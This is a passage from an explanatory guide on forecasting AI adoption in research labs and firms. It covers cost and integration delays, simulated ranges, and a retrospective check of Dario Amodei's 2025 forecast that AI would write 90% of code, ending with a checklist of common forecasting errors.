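| Outside firm | The limit | The API price | 0.90 years | 2 years | 2.9 years | November 2030 |

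The lab in the first row will pay five times the limit, so the agent's cost only has to halve before the lab will use it. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, that takes a little over three months. When chips are scarce, the cost has to fall to an eighth for the same lab, which adds more than six months.

The outside firm waits only about a month longer for an acceptable price than the lab with scarce chips. Integration accounts for almost all of the remaining difference, so the firm would still have taken two years even if the agent had been affordable from the start.

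A 13-fold fall is the fast case for a frontier lab. At the fivefold rate suggested earlier as a starting point, the three waits would be 0.7, 1.5 and 3.4 years.

### Replacing single values with ranges

Every input is uncertain, so the forecaster should give each one a range and simulate the result. A short program draws a value for each input, calculates the adoption date, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. In the sorted list of dates, the 1,000th, 5,000th and 9,000th are the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. If the calculated wait for the price to fall is negative, the program has to set it to zero, or in some draws the lab will adopt the agent before the agent can do the task.

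The table gives three equally likely values for each input for the lab with scarce chips. These values are also invented, except for the yearly falls in cost, which are the three rates suggested earlier for frontier labs. With every input at its middle value, the lab adopts the agent in July 2029. The last two columns show how far that date moves when only one input changes.

| Input | Early | Middle | Late | Adoption date | Difference |
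|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability date (T) | July 2027 | January 2028 | January 2030 | January 2029 to July 2031 | 30 months |
| Times too expensive (M) | 3.3 | 10 | 30 | November 2028 to March 2030 | 16 months |
| Value of chips relative to the API price (c) | 1.3 | 4 | 12 | November 2028 to March 2030 | 16 months |
| Times the limit the lab will pay (w) | 15 | 5 | 1.7 | November 2028 to March 2030 | 16 months |
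| Yearly fall in cost (d) | 13-fold | 5-fold | 3-fold | January 2029 to February 2030 | 13 months |
| Integration (I) | 1 month | 3 months | 12 months | May 2029 to April 2030 | 11 months |

There are only 729 combinations of these values, so a spreadsheet can list them all instead of drawing at random. The median adoption date is March 2030, and about 80% of the dates fall between May 2028 and May 2032. The lab has adopted the agent by the start of 2029 in 25% of combinations and by the start of 2031 in 69%.

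Using only the middle values gives a date eight months earlier than the median, mainly because the late capability date is two years after the middle one, while the early date is only six months before it.

For this lab, the capability date matters more than any other single input. However, M, c and w multiply one another, and changing all three from their early to their late values would delay adoption by 40 months. For the outside firm, integration could matter most. If it could take from one to four years, that alone would move the date by three years. So when forecasting for a lab, a forecaster with limited time should study what agents can do, and when forecasting for a firm like this one, how the organisation works.

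Some inputs become easier to measure over time. If the first agent that can do the task turns out to be 30 times too expensive instead of ten times, the middle forecast moves eight months later. Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which observations would force a reassessment, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own.

### When delays overlap or depend on each other

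Suppose the outside firm spends one of its two years of integration on legal review, permissions and tidying its data, none of which requires an affordable agent. If it starts this work on the capability date, it will finish at about the time the price becomes acceptable. The second year of integration then brings the total wait to 2.0 years instead of 2.9, because only the longer of two overlapping delays adds to the total.

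The firm will spend a year preparing for an agent it can't yet afford only if it is fairly confident that prices will fall. A cautious firm might take the full 2.9 years.

Better AI can also shorten integration. Sarma and colleagues suggest that sufficiently capable systems might speed up their own deployment, and warn against assuming that historical gaps between capability and deployment will hold for AI. In the firm's case, by the time the price is acceptable, newer agents might be able to rewrite the old software that hinders their integration. If they halved the second year's work, the total wait would fall to 1.5 years. The forecaster should therefore base the estimate of integration time on the models that will exist when the work starts, which may be much better than those available at the capability date.

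Other dependencies make late dates more likely. A chip shortage raises the value of the lab's chips and slows the fall in prices. In the simulation above, the two vary independently, and the lab waits more than three years after the capability date in 13% of combinations. If the highest chip value always comes with the slowest fall in cost, and the lowest with the fastest, that share rises to 20%. To include this dependency, the program can first draw whether there is a shortage and then draw both inputs accordingly.

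For the same reason, adding up the late value of every delay doesn't give a sensible late date. Here it gives November 2035, which requires all six inputs to be at their latest values at once. That happens in only one of the 729 combinations, and the 90th percentile is more than three years earlier.

### Most tasks, the last task and faster research

A forecast for automating a whole job needs one date for most of its tasks and another for all of them. Suppose a job has ten tasks, each with an independent 90% chance of being routine work for AI by 2030. The chance that AI does at least eight of them by then is 93%, but the chance that it does all ten is only 35%. The gap is smaller if one advance would make several tasks automatable at once, but a single task that is hard to automate can still delay full automation for years.

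Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a similar series of milestones in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a podcast interview from early 2026. AI first writes 90% of the lines of code, then all of them. It then does 90% of software engineers' tasks from start to finish, including setting up computing clusters and writing memos, and later all of engineers' current tasks. Even then, Amodei expects engineers to have new, higher-level work, such as managing the AI. A 90% fall in demand for engineers comes after that. Amodei expects companies to move through these stages very quickly, but a forecast still needs a separate date for each one.

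None of these dates shows how much faster research goes, so the forecaster has to estimate that separately. In the debugging example, suppose faults take up a tenth of a project's time and agents instantly fix four fifths of them. If everything else takes as long as before, the lab's research goes about 9% faster. The forecaster could then predict that by July 2028 the lab will have handed over most of its debugging and sped up its research by that amount. Forecasting the overall pace of the lab's research would also require adding the effects of other automated tasks and of computing power.

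Anthropic's figures for 2026 show how far the measures can diverge. The eightfold rise in code per engineer was for the second quarter. In the third, the average engineer's daily contribution was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's amended share prospectus. In March, the median estimate among 130 employees was that the model Mythos Preview multiplied their output by 4, The Decoder reports, though the company thought the true figure was a little lower. METR's central estimate of the speedup in model improvement was only about 2 times.

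If engineers spend half their time coding, the formula METR used to convert code into productivity implies that 45 times as much code makes them 6.7 times as productive. That would mean productivity more than doubled in one quarter. More likely, much of the extra code was worth less than the old code, or the two quarterly figures count different things.

### Testing the approach on a forecast from 2025

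Few forecasts about AI's share of research work are old enough to check. One exception is Amodei's forecast of 10 March 2025, in the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He expected a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and said AI "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure.

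Amodei didn't say whose code his forecast covered. Fortune (2025) took it to mean 90% of all code. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published in October 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used what it called a charitable reading, under which the forecast covered only Anthropic. It still concluded that the forecast had probably failed. The table shows how much the answer depends on where the code is written and what people count.

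| Date | Whose code | What the figure counts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic | Merged code | Low single digits |
| October 2025 | Anthropic | Merged lines, as estimated by Redwood Research | About 50% |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | Code across the company | 70% to 90% |
| January 2026 (publication date) | US programmers on GitHub | Python functions | About 29% |
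| Spring 2026 | OpenAI | Unclear | About 80% |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Merged code | Over 80% |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Contributions to its codebase | Over 90% |

The two January figures come from Fortune (2026), which also reports that Microsoft and Salesforce had put AI's share of their code at about 30%. OpenAI's figure comes from its president, Brockman. The Next Web notes that this figure could mean either that AI writes 80% of the lines or that it plays some part in 80% of the coding.

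On the narrow reading, the forecast came true about a year late. Anthropic reported more than 80% in May 2026 and more than 90% in September, 14 and 18 months after Amodei spoke. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, so they don't give a precise date. Redwood Research had thought 9 to 15 months was more realistic, which was closer but possibly still too early.

The forecast looks more accurate if the count includes useful scripts that people run only once. On that count, Redwood Research thought AI's share at Anthropic was probably already closer to 90% than to 50% in October 2025. But the forecast was far off for professional programming as a whole, and none of the figures from outside the labs is close to 90%.

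Even Anthropic's own statements were hard to reconcile. In autumn 2025, Amodei said it was "absolutely true" that AI wrote 90% of the code within Anthropic. When asked to confirm this, he said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". He again said it had happened at Anthropic in the interview with Patel, around the time a company spokesperson gave a range of 70% to 90%. A forecast that named the company, the type of code and the source of the final figure would have avoided most of this argument.

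Amodei was right about what programmers would still do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent and found that in a typical session people made most of the decisions about what to do, while the agent made most of those about how to do it. Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September 2026, but that same month Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reported a much lower figure for the research itself.

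### Was it capability or adoption?

Inside Anthropic, price probably explains little of the delay, because the company doesn't pay the API price for its own models. Adoption explains some of it. By October 2025, AI was writing about 90% of merged code on a minority of teams, while the company average was nearer 50%. All these teams worked for the company that built the model, so the other teams may have been slower to change how they worked. The model may also have handled their code badly, which would be a lack of capability.

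Capability seems to be the larger cause. Anthropic says its code output per engineer began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work on their own for longer. At OpenAI, Brockman has said that models went from doing about 20% of typical engineering tasks to about 80% in December 2025. His figures are an executive's impression and cover tasks rather than lines of code. But if they are even roughly right, AI couldn't have done most of a lab's engineering by September 2025, even if the staff had been eager to use it.

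Outside the labs, adoption matters much more. Anthropic sold its coding agent to other companies, so they could have used much the same models. The gap between 29% and Anthropic's 70% to 90% overstates the effect of slow adoption, because the GitHub study covered code written before it was published and Microsoft's figure dates from April 2025. Some of these programmers also work on older or more unusual software. Still, Amodei told Patel that individual developers and start-ups take up new coding tools many months before large companies. Large companies have to get legal approval, give everyone access, change security permissions and rewrite old software that checks new code.

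Patel doubted that such obstacles explain much, and suggested that people blame slow adoption when the AI isn't good enough. He argued that an AI can read a company's documents in minutes, and a company can copy a model it has already vetted, so taking on AI should be easier than hiring people, which companies do all the time. Amodei replied that large companies still take longer to adopt Claude Code even though it is very easy to set up, but that they are adopting it faster than they usually adopt new technology.

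A forecaster can test Patel's suspicion by comparing organisations that have the same model and do similar work. If start-ups already use the agent for a task that large companies still do by hand, the large companies' delay is mostly due to slow adoption. If even the lab that built the agent doesn't use it for the task, capability is the more likely obstacle. By this test, Amodei's forecast of what AI could do at the labs was too early, and anyone who applied it to all code also left out the time other companies needed to adopt AI.

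Redwood Research also tried to score Amodei's forecast. It read "three to six months" as a roughly 65% chance of success within six months, and guessed that its own forecast would have beaten his by a little over one bit, meaning it would have given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability he did. One result is not enough to show how far to correct other forecasts from lab executives. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, so forecasters should write milestones that someone can score this way.

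### A checklist of common errors

| Error | How to spot it |
|---|---|
| The forecast names no adopter or share of the work | People who agree on the figures still disagree about whether it came true |
| It counts a delay twice | The milestone already requires AI to be cheaper than people, or the trend comes from actual use, but the forecaster adds the full delay anyway |
| It uses the API price as a lab's cost | The date doesn't change when chips become scarce |
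| It adds delays that overlap | The adopter does nothing to prepare until the price is acceptable |
| It allows negative waits | Some simulated adoption dates come before the capability date |
| It adds up the worst cases | The late date requires every input to go badly at once |
| It treats most of the work as all of it | One date covers both "90% of code" and "no more programmers" |
| It treats use as acceleration | The forecast speed-up equals the increase in code or agent-hours |
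| It blames adoption for a lack of capability | The lab that built the agent doesn't use it for the task either |
| It blames capability for slow adoption | Similar organisations already use the same model for the same work |
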